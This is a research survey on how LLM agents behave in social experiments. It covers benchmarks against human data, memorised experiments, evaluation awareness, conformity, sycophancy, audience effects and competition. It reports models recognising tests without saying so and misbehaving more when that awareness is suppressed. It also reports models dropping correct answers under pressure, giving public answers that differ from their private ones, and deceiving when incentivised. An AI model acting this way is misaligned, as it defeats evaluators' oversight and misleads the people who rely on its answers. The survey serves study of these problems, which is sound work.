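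What counts as realistic interaction depends on the workplace. A tally of earlier answers is a poor imitation of a conversation among people, but it might closely imitate an approval screen that says "2 of 3 approved". What counts as minimal control also depends on the target. An instruction about respecting colleagues is a flaw if the firm added it for the test, but the test needs it if the deployed agent will have the same instruction. Only unawareness applies to both targets with little change, because an agent that recognises the set-up may behave unusually in either case.

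### Comparing agent groups with human results

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) provides a more systematic test for researchers studying human society. Its benchmark, SILICA, has five environments, each with published human results: a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a set of bargaining games, a number-guessing game and a version of the naming game. Bin Tareaf tested twelve small open-weight models (which anyone can download) in 9,115 runs and required most results to fall within a margin set in advance.

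| Game | Human result | Models that matched it |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, ten rounds | Cooperation in 20–50% of choices | 0 of 12 |
| Public goods, first round | Players contribute about half their points | 8 of 11 |
| Public goods, last round | Players contribute about 15% | 0 of 11 |
| Ultimatum game | Average offer of 40% | 1 of 12 |
| Dictator game | Average gift of 28% | 0 of 12 |
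| Naming game | A shared name always emerges | 10 of 12, most of the time |

In the public goods game, four players each receive 20 points per round. Every point a player puts in the common pool gives 0.4 points to each of the four, which benefits the group but leaves the contributor with fewer points. People start out fairly generous and contribute less over time. Most models started at a similar level, but seven of the eleven contributed more at the end than at the beginning. Human groups contribute more when players can spend points to punish one another, but this option lowered contributions in four of the nine models for which a comparison was possible. A study of only the first round would have missed both differences between models and people.

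Bin Tareaf also changed how the experiments were presented without changing their rules, such as by listing the two possible actions in the opposite order or putting an agent's persona in a table. These changes made a statistically significant difference in 8 of 71 comparisons. Changes to the content, such as giving agents a selfish persona or telling them to reason step by step, did so in 56 of 111. Presentation mattered less often than content, but its effect could be large. Swapping the order of the actions lowered cooperation by 58 percentage points for one model, Qwen3-14B. Groups built on another model, Phi-3, formed a convention in 90% of runs when their personas were written in sentences and in none when the personas were in a table.

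Results also vary with the design of the agent. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, rebuilt 12 human studies for ten models and four ways of describing the participant. Their main score, which estimates the share of statistical tests on which agents and people would lead to the same conclusion, ranged from 0.36 to 0.59. Giving agents built on Gemini 3 Flash a detailed life story raised their score on studies of individual thinking from 0.50 to 0.67, but lowered it on strategic games from 0.51 to 0.20. A researcher who picks the agent design after seeing such results can make agents look more or less human, which is the "translation hacking" that Deck and colleagues warn about.

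These scores are also evidence against the simplest worry about memorised experiments, which is that models recite published findings. Several of the 12 studies are among the most famous in psychology, and the models have very likely read about them. If the models were reciting the findings, their results should match them more often.

### Memory or calculation

A more direct way to detect memorised behaviour is to change an experiment so that it no longer rewards the published result. Barrie and Törnberg objected that models in the naming game might be reproducing what they had read. This is hard to settle while the action a model would remember is also the one the game rewards.

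Bin Tareaf changed the ultimatum game to test whether models copy human behaviour or follow the incentive. In this game, one player proposes how to split 100 points, and the other accepts or rejects. Normally a rejection leaves both with nothing, yet people often reject offers below about a third of the total. In the changed version, a player who rejects receives 40 points, and so does better by rejecting any offer below 40. Offers between 30 and 40 distinguish the two behaviours, because a player who copies humans accepts them and a player who follows the incentive rejects them. Models acting as proposers rarely made such offers, so Bin Tareaf presented a fixed series of offers from 10 to 50 points.

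Only one of the twelve models, a version of DeepSeek's R1 trained to reason at length, consistently rejected offers up to 37 and accepted those of 40 and above. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37. A model that had memorised human behaviour would do the same, but Qwen3-32B had shown no such limit in the normal game. Most of the other models barely responded to the payoffs, which memorisation explains poorly. Qwen3-8B, for example, accepted every offer in both versions, taking 10 points when it could have had 40.

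A neater example comes from the prisoner's dilemma, where people often cooperate until the last round and then defect, because their partner can no longer retaliate. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperation was always the better choice. Qwen3-32B cooperated in the first nine rounds, then defected in 32% of final rounds. Defecting had no benefit, so the most natural explanation is that the model was reproducing a memorised script. Of the ten models tested this way, three showed last-round defection.

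Bin Tareaf also asked the models, outside the game, whether they recognised each experiment. Their answers did not predict any of their behaviour in the altered games. This weakens the inference from Zhou and colleagues' 47.6%, since a model can apparently name an experiment without reproducing its result. But Bin Tareaf's models are small, and most are much less capable than the best current models, so larger models may behave differently.

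In Bin Tareaf's naming game, showing every agent the names in the same order sped up agreement. Groups built on six models agreed as early as the stopping rule could detect, and in the five with saved records every early choice was the first name on the list. Bin Tareaf initially concluded that the agents were recalling a convention instead of negotiating one. But when each agent received its own order, groups built on those five models needed 75 to 129 interactions instead of 50. They still settled on a common name, so they shared a preference for the name itself, but some negotiation was now needed. Ashery and colleagues had avoided the problem by shuffling their list from the start.

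### Recognising a test

A model may also suspect that it is being tested without knowing what the test measures. An agent processing invoices might notice that the supplier's address is fictional, even if it has never heard of conformity research. Conversely, a model might recognise a prisoner's dilemma and still treat the payoffs as real.

Researchers can measure evaluation awareness by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, or by asking the model directly. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, did both with Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 2025. The model often mentioned testing in its reasoning, and when it read transcripts of real evaluations, it almost always identified them as tests of alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.

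The two methods can give very different answers. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026) includes tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Anyone who read only the model's remarks would have concluded that awareness was falling. (The 80% is hard to interpret without the rate of false alarms, since a model that called every conversation a test would score 100%.)

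Researchers can also use a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) probed six open-weight models of 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built each probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described a test or real use, then tried it on benchmark questions and real user conversations. For every model, the best probe ranked a benchmark question as more test-like than a real conversation over 70% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness of being tested, and the probe's score for a prompt had almost no relation to whether the model mentioned a test.

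Larger models seem to distinguish tests from real use more clearly. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluation awareness increased steadily with size across 15 models of up to 70 billion parameters. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that internal analysis detected an unspoken suspicion of testing in about 29% of test transcripts from Claude Mythos Preview, a more recent commercial model. This figure is second-hand and comes from a different method than the 80% for Opus 4.6, so comparing the two can't show a decline.

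### Do realistic tests help?

Models are sometimes less likely to recognise a test when it is more realistic. The preliminary project *Rephrasing reduces eval awareness* rewrote questions from mathematics datasets, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then generally failed to recognise them as tests.

*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* studied scenarios in which an agent has an opportunity to misbehave, and found that the agent's awareness of being tested depended on whether the task was plausible rather than on how realistic the scenario was. In the invoice test, copying the firm's letterhead would therefore help less than giving the agent a task the firm would really give it. A thread in which three people demand payment of an obviously fraudulent invoice could look like a test however authentic the documents are. The same study eliminated awareness even in capable models by removing instructions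 to reflect on their own thinking. Researchers commonly include such instructions so that they can read the reasoning, but the instructions may partly create the awareness they are meant to reveal.

These fixes may become less effective as models improve. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that, among models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, larger ones rely less on the format of a prompt and more on its context. Creating a convincing context takes much more work than rewriting a multiple-choice question.

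### Does recognition change behaviour?

The best evidence that recognising a test influences a model's behaviour comes from steering, in which researchers strengthen or weaken a pattern in the model's internal activity and observe what changes. Steering can control how often a model mentions testing. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) steered the reasoning model QwQ on one set of harmful requests and could either lower this rate from 22.9% to zero or raise it to 54.7%.

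Anthropic steered Opus 4.6 to see whether its conduct would change as well. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes the result. Suppressing one pattern associated with being tested led to fewer remarks about testing and moderately more misaligned behaviour. Suppressing other such patterns, or random ones, had much smaller effects. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a similar result for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The smaller effects of the random patterns make it unlikely that steering simply damaged the model. But the pattern with the largest effect might encode something besides recognition of a test, such as general caution. That only one of the test-related patterns had much effect also slightly weakens the case that recognition explains the change in behaviour.

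Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour*, came to a different conclusion by editing the written reasoning of eight open-weight models. They inserted a sentence about being tested, or removed such sentences, and let the model continue. As a control, they inserted self-reflective sentences that did not mention testing. Across four sets of questions, on safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and politics, inserting a sentence about being tested about a third of the way through the reasoning had almost no effect on the answers. Even when models brought up testing themselves, their answers differed by at most 3.7 percentage points from their answers when they did not mention it.

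In one exception, a remark about testing at the very start of the reasoning made models 11.3 points more likely to give a noncommittal answer to political questions. Knecht and colleagues suspect that models settle on an answer early and mention the test afterwards, in which case the remark would not influence the answer. Another explanation is that models remain aware of the test without saying so. When the researchers removed a remark about testing, many models produced another, sometimes even after 20 attempts to remove it. Models also already gave very few bad answers to the safety and alignment questions, so awareness had little room to improve them.

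The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Editing the text shows that mentioning a test has little influence, while steering suggests that an unspoken representation of the test can have more, at least in some Claude models. *Eval-related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts*, an independent researcher's report on 32,000 runs of six models, also fits this account, because the prompt's framing predicted changes in refusals better than remarks in the reasoning did. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research also considers the evidence consistent with an effect of evaluation awareness on behaviour but says that questions about causality remain.

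Hardly any of this work involves groups of agents, so it bears only indirectly on social behaviour. An artificial test is better suited to measuring a difference between two conditions than to measuring the rate of a behaviour. Apollo wanted to know whether Opus 4.6 would misbehave at all. It found no serious misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model talked about being tested so much that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. The firm has an easier task if it only compares threads with and without two earlier approvals, because both kinds of thread are equally artificial, and an agent that is generally more careful in tests will be more careful in both.

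This protection fails if the approvals make the thread look like a conformity experiment. The firm can check by showing the model both kinds of thread afterwards and asking what each was for. If its answers mention a possible test much more often for threads with approvals, the firm should disguise the approvals better before it attributes any difference to the influence of colleagues.

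## How does social pressure change what agents say and do?

The thread about the faulty invoice puts several kinds of pressure on the firm's agent. Two agents have already approved the invoice, a sales manager is complaining about the delay, and everyone in the thread can read the agent's reply. If the firm kept only the agent that cleared the most invoices, the agent would also face competition. An agent might resist one kind of pressure and give way to another, so it helps to study them separately.

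| Pressure | What researchers change | What they measure | What a question to one agent alone would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority that disagrees | How many others give a wrong answer, and who they are | How often the agent drops a correct answer for theirs | The correct answer |
| A person who insists | The person's rank or complaint, and how often they object | How often and how soon the agent gives in | The first reply, before any objection |
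| An audience | Who will see the answer, and what the agent owes them | The gap between public and private answers | One answer, with nothing to compare it to |
| Competition for reward | Whether success depends on beating rivals or winning people over | False or harmful statements | How honest the agent is when it gains nothing by lying |

### A majority that disagrees

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to judge the lengths of lines after everyone else in the group had given the same wrong answer. People went along with the group about 32% of the time, but only 5.5% of the time when one other member gave the right answer, according to figures cited in *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026).

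Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, adapted this design for language models. Their benchmark, BenchForm, has 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. A model answers each question alone, then again after six other agents have all given the same wrong answer. The agents' wrong answers lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 14.9 percentage points. In another version, the six agents answered several earlier questions correctly before giving a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by 22.6 points.

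*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) presents a larger benchmark of 23 open-weight models. Each model is tested only on questions it has already answered correctly, so accuracy without pressure is 100% by construction. The table gives the share of these correct answers that models replaced with their peers' wrong answer.

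| What the peers do | General knowledge (MMLU) | Hard science (GPQA) | Factual recall (SimpleQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peer gives a wrong answer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| A majority gives it, but one peer is right | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| All four peers give it | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| All four give it and sound certain | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| All four give it with a short reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

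Some of the original answers must have been lucky guesses, which a model has little basis for keeping. To allow for this, Hussain and Nielbo looked separately at answers the model had kept when faced with one wrong peer. Four wrong peers still overturned 14.7% of these in general knowledge and 34.4% in hard science.

Their models have at most 70 billion parameters, but more capable models also conform. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found conformity in every model it tested, mostly toward answers close to the model's own, and found that ten peers often had no more influence than five.

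It's less clear that these models are responding to a group. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) inserted six lines between a model's first and second attempts at a question, each asserting the same wrong answer. When nobody was named as the source, models abandoned 66.5% of their correct answers. Attributing the lines to numbered people lowered this to 57.4%, and attributing them to a panel of expert professors raised it to 79.4%. Asking the model to check its answer, without these lines, changed 10.3%.

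Similarly, the bare number in Yang's study affected agents about as much as a neighbour's opinion did. Unless a benchmark includes a version with no speaker, researchers can therefore mistake an effect that comes mostly from repeated text for social influence. However, Hu and Qu's six models are small (1.5 to 9 billion parameters), and a line such as "The answer is B" can carry social meaning even without a name attached, because a model might treat it as a correction from the user.

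### Conformity or reasonable updating?

An agent that changes its answer after hearing from colleagues may simply have learned something. Suppose the firm's agent reads the invoice and estimates an 80% chance that it is faulty, or odds of 4 to 1. A colleague who judges both faulty and sound invoices correctly 70% of the time then says it is sound. The colleague would say this about 30% of faulty invoices and 70% of sound ones, so the agent should multiply its odds by 30/70. That lowers them to about 1.7 to 1, or a probability of 63%.

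If a second colleague, just as reliable, checks the invoice independently and agrees, the probability falls to 42%. The agent should now think that the invoice is probably sound. But if the second colleague only copied the first, the second approval is worth nothing. The probability stays at 63%, and an agent that changes its mind has gone further than the evidence allows. A conformity test would count both changes of mind in the same way. (Even at 42% the agent should probably hold the payment, since paying a faulty invoice may cost much more than a short delay.)

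Researchers can tell conformity from updating by varying both the factors that should affect a reasonable agent and those that should not. One factor that should matter is what the agent already knows. Across 57 subjects in the general knowledge test, Hussain and Nielbo's models conformed much less in subjects where they were more accurate (a correlation of −0.92).

Peers' past accuracy ought to affect how much an agent defers to them, but the results are mixed. In Weng and colleagues' BenchForm, GPT-4o gave up 24.4% of its correct answers under pressure from peers with no record and 37.9% under pressure from peers who had been right before. A reasonable agent would also defer more to peers with a good record. Gemma 2 deferred less to them, giving up 28.4% of its correct answers, compared with 39.7% when the peers had no record. Weng and colleagues also tested peers who had been wrong in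 earlier rounds but were now right. Llama 3.1 405B then got 43.2% of the questions it had answered correctly alone wrong, apparently because it distrusted the peers who now agreed with it. Some of this distrust may be reasonable, since an answer from a source that is always wrong is likely to be wrong too, but nobody had told the model that the peers' earlier answers were wrong.

Meaningless group labels can change how often models follow their peers. Soffer and colleagues told models that they belonged to Group Blue and that their seven peers, who all gave the same wrong answer, belonged to Group Blue or Group Green. Twelve open-weight models followed the peers 13.3% of the time without labels, 16.4% when the peers were blue and 4.2% when they were green. It's hard to explain this as updating, because the colour carries no information about who is right.

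When a model's own group was wrong, a correct answer from a member of the other group could also make the model follow its own group more often (21.4% against 16.7% without the ally, averaged over three kinds of group). Asking models to reason before answering halved conformity in the unlabelled case, to 6.7%, and removed most of the effects of group labels.

Repeating a line shouldn't count as extra evidence, but Hu and Qu found that it could be more persuasive than adding new speakers. Models seem to update reasonably to some extent, but they also respond to cues that have no value as evidence.

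If the peers in a test are always wrong, an agent that never listens gets the best score, even if it would also ignore correct answers. Hussain and Nielbo avoid this by also measuring *receptivity*, how often a model that was wrong alone adopts a correct answer from its peers. Weng and colleagues had found that prompting Llama 3 70B to double-check its answer reduced how often it followed trusted peers into an error from 44.4% to 22.8%. In Hussain and Nielbo's general knowledge test, the same method helped models keep 7.9 points more of their correct answers but made them accept 15.3 points fewer corrections. All five methods that demanded an immediate answer had this trade-off. Step-by-step reasoning improved both measures, by 7.2 and 9.6 points, but only in subjects where the models could work out the answer themselves, because they then had more to go on than their first answer and their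 peers' answers.

So if the firm tells the agent to trust its own judgement, the agent may also stop listening to a colleague who has spotted a fault. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) found that, in group discussions, following a better-informed majority improved the group's result, while following a worse-informed one damaged it. In groups of models, one such event could decide whether the group gained or lost. The models' revisions also tracked their peers' choices more closely than people's revisions did.

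Psychologists distinguish *informational* conformity, following others to be right, from *normative* conformity, following them to fit in. Most benchmarks use questions with correct answers, which makes it hard to isolate normative conformity. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) therefore uses decisions that have no correct answer. Agents then can't follow the group to be right, although they might still treat others' preferences as useful information about what to choose.

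### A person who insists

A sales manager who writes five times that an invoice is fine has given one opinion, so the repeats should not change the agent's estimate unless they contain something new. Yet in *SPINE* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations, every model gave way more often as the number of turns grew. *SPINE* counts a collapse as a response to pressure only if the model stated the correct position in its first reply, so that ignorance is not counted as giving in. Some models conceded a little and later returned to the correct position, which a test that stopped at the concession would have missed.

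Models can change their answers even when a user objects without giving a reason. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed 4–11% of their answers when asked "Are you sure?" and 15–34% when a user made a false counter-claim. OpenAI's o3, the best of the reasoning models in single-turn tests, still abandoned a correct judgement in 18% of trials.

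People tend to question wrong answers, so an agent could reasonably treat an objection as weak evidence of an error. It should then correct its wrong answers at least as readily as it abandons its right ones. But *Not One Belief* (2026) found that empty challenges made correct answers wrong without correcting wrong ones. In Hu and Qu's experiment, a request to double-check made 10.3% of correct answers wrong and corrected 7.6% of wrong ones, a slightly better result that still doesn't justify making the request.

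*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) gave agents a norm and varied the authority behind it, from a casual remark by a few people to an order from an executive. Average conformity across eight models stayed between 80% and 88% and did not tend to rise with authority. Researchers who tested only the executive's order would have found high conformity and might have attributed it to obedience. Hu and Qu's expert panel did have an effect, but it claimed superior knowledge, which is a better reason to change an answer than rank.

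What a user disputes seems to affect a model's response more than how the user applies pressure. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) analyses 103,939 replies from eight models, two of them also tested with maximum reasoning. Each faced the same 200 items under 13 pressure conditions, in four-turn conversations. Whether models conceded depended mainly on how hard it was for them to check the user's claim and whether their safety training covered the subject. In a statistical model of the replies, removing these task differences reduced the fit (McFadden's R²) by 0.485, while removing the choice of pressure tactic reduced it by only 0.009. Models conceded "anchored facts" 1.3% of the time, but on logic puzzles they adopted the user's answer more often as the number of clues needed to refute it grew. Most concessions on hard items came from models that couldn't reliably solve them.

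This fits Hussain and Nielbo's results, where conformity was highest for obscure facts that a model could neither derive nor look up. *SPINE* suggests that training also plays a role, because developers penalise models for endorsing stereotypes but have no equivalent training for defending an ordinary fact against a persistent person. That an invoice is missing paperwork is an ordinary fact. The firm might therefore gain more by giving its agent access to the purchase orders than by instructing it to resist pressure from managers.

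People often make new claims when they complain. *MedPRESS* (2026) uses a simulated patient who states an unsafe medical belief in the first of five turns, without pressing the model, and then argues against its caution in the other four. The patient first cites personal experience and accuses the model of ignoring it, then appeals to friends and family, and then to articles and videos. In one case about taking two products that both contain acetaminophen (paracetamol), GPT-OSS-120B gave safe advice for three turns and then agreed with the patient. A test with only one question would have missed this change. But each turn of the script is more forceful than the last and uses a different argument, so the model might have changed its answer because of accumulated pressure or because of the articles. Presenting the same arguments in a different order would help to separate these explanations.

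### An audience

The firm's agent might also approve the invoice because the sales manager will read its reply. To study this, a researcher has to vary who sees an answer while keeping the facts the same. Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026) did this in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* by asking each agent for every answer twice, once off the record and once in public. They told the agent that the other participant would never see the off-the-record answer, and only the public one entered the conversation.

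Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues had two agents built on the same model discuss a decision for five rounds. In the three scenarios, the agents discussed whether to promote an employee, endorse a climate bill or submit a scientific manuscript. Their roles gave them reasons to disagree, and the prompts contained no instruction to agree or to persuade each other. The study compared five versions of the agents' relationship. One added nothing to the roles. Two added a past or an expected future that strengthened the original roles. The other two made open disagreement risky for one agent, for example because it owed its counterpart a favour or would soon depend on their support. Each combination of scenario and relationship was run five times on each of ten models, for a total of 750 runs.

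The targeted agent's public and private decisions differed in 2.8% of turns with no added history and in 0.5% when the added history supported its role, so extra background did not cause a gap by itself. They differed in 39.9% of turns when disagreeing would harm the agent's interests. The rate for the other agent, which had no such reason to give way, stayed at 0.6%. In the promotion scenario, one agent wrote off the record that it had "publicly aligned with the committee to maintain momentum and honor my sponsor's influence", while the evidence for the promotion remained insufficient.

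The average hides very large differences between models. When agents had something to lose by disagreeing, the gap was 9.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, 60–67% for GPT-5.4 and over 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The reported standard error of 1.3 points for the average looks too small. It matches the value obtained by treating all 1,500 turns as independent, but they come from 300 runs of only three scenarios. The effect is far too large to be due to chance, but its size could be quite different in a fourth scenario.

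Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues explicitly do not treat an agent's private answer as its real view, and their data support that choice. When Claude Opus 4.6 expected to depend on its counterpart later, it took the counterpart's side in 36.0% of public answers and 26.7% of private ones, compared with 1.3% of each without that expectation. Yet it looks almost immune to pressure if one considers only the gap between its public and private answers. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite took the counterpart's side in a third of its answers in both channels, so its gap was zero. Private answers are therefore not free of pressure, since the agent still has the same role and relationship in its prompt, and a small gap can mean that it gave in both publicly and privately.

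The promise of confidentiality may also work as a demand characteristic. In stories, people often say one thing in a meeting and another afterwards, and a model may continue that pattern when a prompt supplies a powerful sponsor and a private channel. Even the agent that nobody had pressured sometimes confessed off the record, for example that its proposal was "weaker than I've made it sound publicly". The small gaps in the other conditions show that a promise of confidentiality alone doesn't change decisions, but they don't rule out a combined effect of the promise and the sponsor.

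The private answer would deserve more weight if it predicted the agent's other behaviour. Researchers could give the agent a secret vote that decides the promotion, or have it report confidentially to an auditor, and see which answer the vote or report matches. If the private answer changed with each new reader, the agent would seem to be adapting that answer to its audience too. Even then, the gap between the public and private answers would be a useful warning. If the firm's agent approves an invoice in the thread but advises against it in a private note, someone should check the invoice, whichever answer is "real".

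Agents may also converge when they have no reason to please anyone. In *The Social Laboratory*, Reza reports that debating agents reached high agreement without being told to, measured by how similar their statements were in meaning. However, similar statements can still support opposite decisions. When Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues added no relationship between their two agents, the agents took the same side in at most 12% of turns for any model.

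### Competition for reward

Competition can change a model before anyone gives it a task, if developers train it on the outputs that win. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, in sales, elections and social media. In the sales version, a model wrote two pitches for a real product. Twenty simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different personas, commented on both and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning pitches, and in one variant also on the customers' comments. They instructed the models in the prompts to stay truthful.

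The trained models usually beat their untrained versions, and another model, GPT-4o, judged more of their messages to be false or harmful. For example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. The rate of such messages rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. The largest increase was 188.6%, for disinformation in Qwen's social media posts.

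These percentages are relative increases, and the underlying rates are low. Disinformation in Qwen's posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts, while the model won 57.5% of contests against its untrained version. The 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing that El and Zou report for Llama was from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches in a thousand. Disinformation in Llama's posts fell from 7.8% to 5.5% even as the posts became more popular, so a model can become more popular without spreading more disinformation.

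The audience was also simulated, and its members chose between messages without seeing the product description or news article behind them. Real customers can look things up, return a misdescribed product and leave a bad review, and El and Zou acknowledge that such penalties might reduce the effect. When they replaced the customers' biographies with demographic profiles, misrepresentation in sales and populist rhetoric in elections still increased on average, but election disinformation did not, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly. They also tested one trained model's product descriptions on people, who preferred them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This showed that the model's appeal carried over to people, but did not test whether people reward or punish false claims.

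El and Zou compared trained models with untrained ones, which does not separate the effect of competitive training from the effect of any training on a model's own output. Comparing the trained models with one trained on randomly chosen pitches would show how much of the change is due to competition.

Newer studies look at agents that compete or face a conflict of interest during the task. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents bidding against each other deceived at a rate above 0.84 without any instructions about deception. Explicit permission to deceive made their bids more densely deceptive but didn't help them win. So the deception was not simply a successful response to the reward, and the agents may have been mistaken about what persuades.

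*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) had agents in a sustainability game announce their next move, then checked whether they made it. The agents broke 44% of their announcements when the rules did not permit lying and 65% when they did. The study counts every mismatch as a lie, but an agent may also announce a plan sincerely and then change it or fail to follow it. Asking for the announcement again just before the move would help separate lies from changes of plan.

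*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) addresses a similar ambiguity by separating lies from ignorance. Its agents handle customer service for a company that would prefer to deny something it owes the customer. Across 18 models and 112 cases, the amount of deception varied substantially by model family and type of business. The study also distinguishes deception the company ordered from deception that arose from its incentive alone. Firms need this distinction because withdrawing an order to deceive is much easier than removing an incentive.

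### What a script leaves out

In most of these experiments, the relationship between the agent and those pressuring it consists of a few sentences of background or a few earlier questions. In BenchForm, five rounds of earlier answers misled Llama 3 70B more often than one round did (44.4% against 33.9%). This suggests that history affects how agents respond to pressure, but five quiz questions are a poor substitute for months of working with a sales manager who is usually right about suppliers but sometimes rushed.

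A script also sends the same next line however the agent replies, whereas a person can notice which argument worked and use it again. The Asch study of frontier models found that models barely moved toward answers far from their own but moved readily toward close ones. It suggests that a person could therefore lead an agent to a distant answer through a series of small, plausible steps, though it infers this from single-step results. For example, a manager might first ask the agent to accept a scanned order form, then an unsigned one, and then a promise to send the form later. A fixed script that asks for the whole concession at once would not show whether this works.

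Finally, nobody loses anything when an agent gives up a quiz answer. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that conformity may change when agents face real stakes, incomplete information and competing goals. The direction of the change is hard to predict. At work, the firm's agent could check the purchase order, which should make it less likely to give in than a model relying only on memory. But the pressure could also be stronger, because the manager would be a real person whose supplier was about to leave, and could call someone with the power to change the agent's instructions.

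## What changes when people and agents share a setting?

People, unlike a script, adapt to the AI agents they deal with, and the agents then respond to the people's new behaviour. Both may therefore behave differently in a mixed group of people and agents than they would in a group of only people or only agents.

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, ran the same game with agents only, with people only and with both. Each round stands for a morning commute. The players choose between two identical roads without knowing what the others will choose. If *n* of the *N* players take a road, the trip on that road takes

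20 + 80*n*/*N* minutes.

Every trip takes 60 minutes when traffic splits evenly between the two roads and 100 minutes when everyone picks the same one. If a share *p* takes one of the roads, the average trip takes 60 + 160(*p* − ½)² minutes, so any imbalance makes it longer.

### A forecast that defeats itself

The first experiments used groups of 50 agents built on GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, with extended reasoning switched off. Every agent's prompt contained the rules, the road it took and its travel time on each of the last five days, and a traffic broadcast. Ezaki and colleagues compared four broadcasts, with ten runs of 60 rounds for each.

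| Daily broadcast | Agents taking the road that was emptier the day before | Agents changing roads each day | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 99% | 96 min |
| Yesterday's travel time on both roads | 69% | 66% | 71 min |
| A tip naming the less crowded road | 54% | 71% | 64 min |
| The tip, plus a warning that many drivers may follow it and congest that road | 4% | 7% | 95 min |

Without a broadcast, almost all the agents on the slow road left it at once. In one run, 29 agents took the slower road and 21 took the other. The next day all 29 switched and 19 of the 21 stayed, so the split became 2 to 48. The tip alone worked well because about half the agents followed it. Trips averaged 64 minutes, not much longer than the 60.8 minutes expected if each of the 50 agents chose a road by coin toss.

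Adding a one-sentence warning made nearly all the agents avoid the emptier road. Suppose 47 agents are on one road and 3 on the other. The trip on the crowded road takes 20 + 80 × 47/50 = 95.2 minutes. If one agent switched alone, its trip would take 20 + 80 × 4/50 = 26.4 minutes. Any of the 47 could save almost 69 minutes by switching, yet hardly any did. The forecast was that drivers would rush to the emptier road, and the agents' response to it kept that road nearly empty. The next day's broadcast then named the same road again. When the researchers continued the ten runs to round 100, none of the groups escaped this pattern.

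Missing information explains only part of this. An agent had its own travel times but not those on the other road, so it might have assumed that the other road was just as slow. But when Ezaki and colleagues added yesterday's times for both roads to the warning, the average trip was still 86 minutes.

The agents still responded to what they read. In some runs, the researchers replaced the tip and warning with plain travel times on day 31. That day, at least 96% of the agents took the road that had been nearly empty, which moved the traffic jam there. Over the following days, the groups' average trip times settled at 67 to 74 minutes.

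The warning helped when few agents received it. With 12 of 50 agents warned and the rest given travel times, the average trip fell to about 64 minutes, from 71 when all 50 received travel times. The harm came from many agents receiving the same warning and responding to it in the same way. Testing one agent would not have revealed the problem, because avoiding a road that is about to fill up is sensible.

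### The same warning, given to people

Ezaki and colleagues then recruited 240 people for twelve online rooms of 20. People in six rooms received the travel times and those in the other six received the tip and warning, in the same words the agents had seen. Participants played 40 rounds and earned a bonus of up to £2 for short trips. The average trip was 62.0 minutes with travel times and 61.8 with the warning, about what it would have been if each person had chosen by tossing a coin. Groups of 20 GPT agents averaged 73 minutes with travel times and 96 with the warning over the same number of rounds.

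Many of the people had reasoned as the agents seemed to. Of the 119 who answered a questionnaire after playing with the warning, 47 said they usually avoided the faster-looking road because they expected others to switch to it. Another 38 said they usually took it, and the rest said they ignored the report or that it depended. Some people followed the report in most rounds and others rarely did, and these habits were stable over the session. But only 11 of 120 people followed it in fewer than 10% of rounds, compared with 98 of 100 agents.

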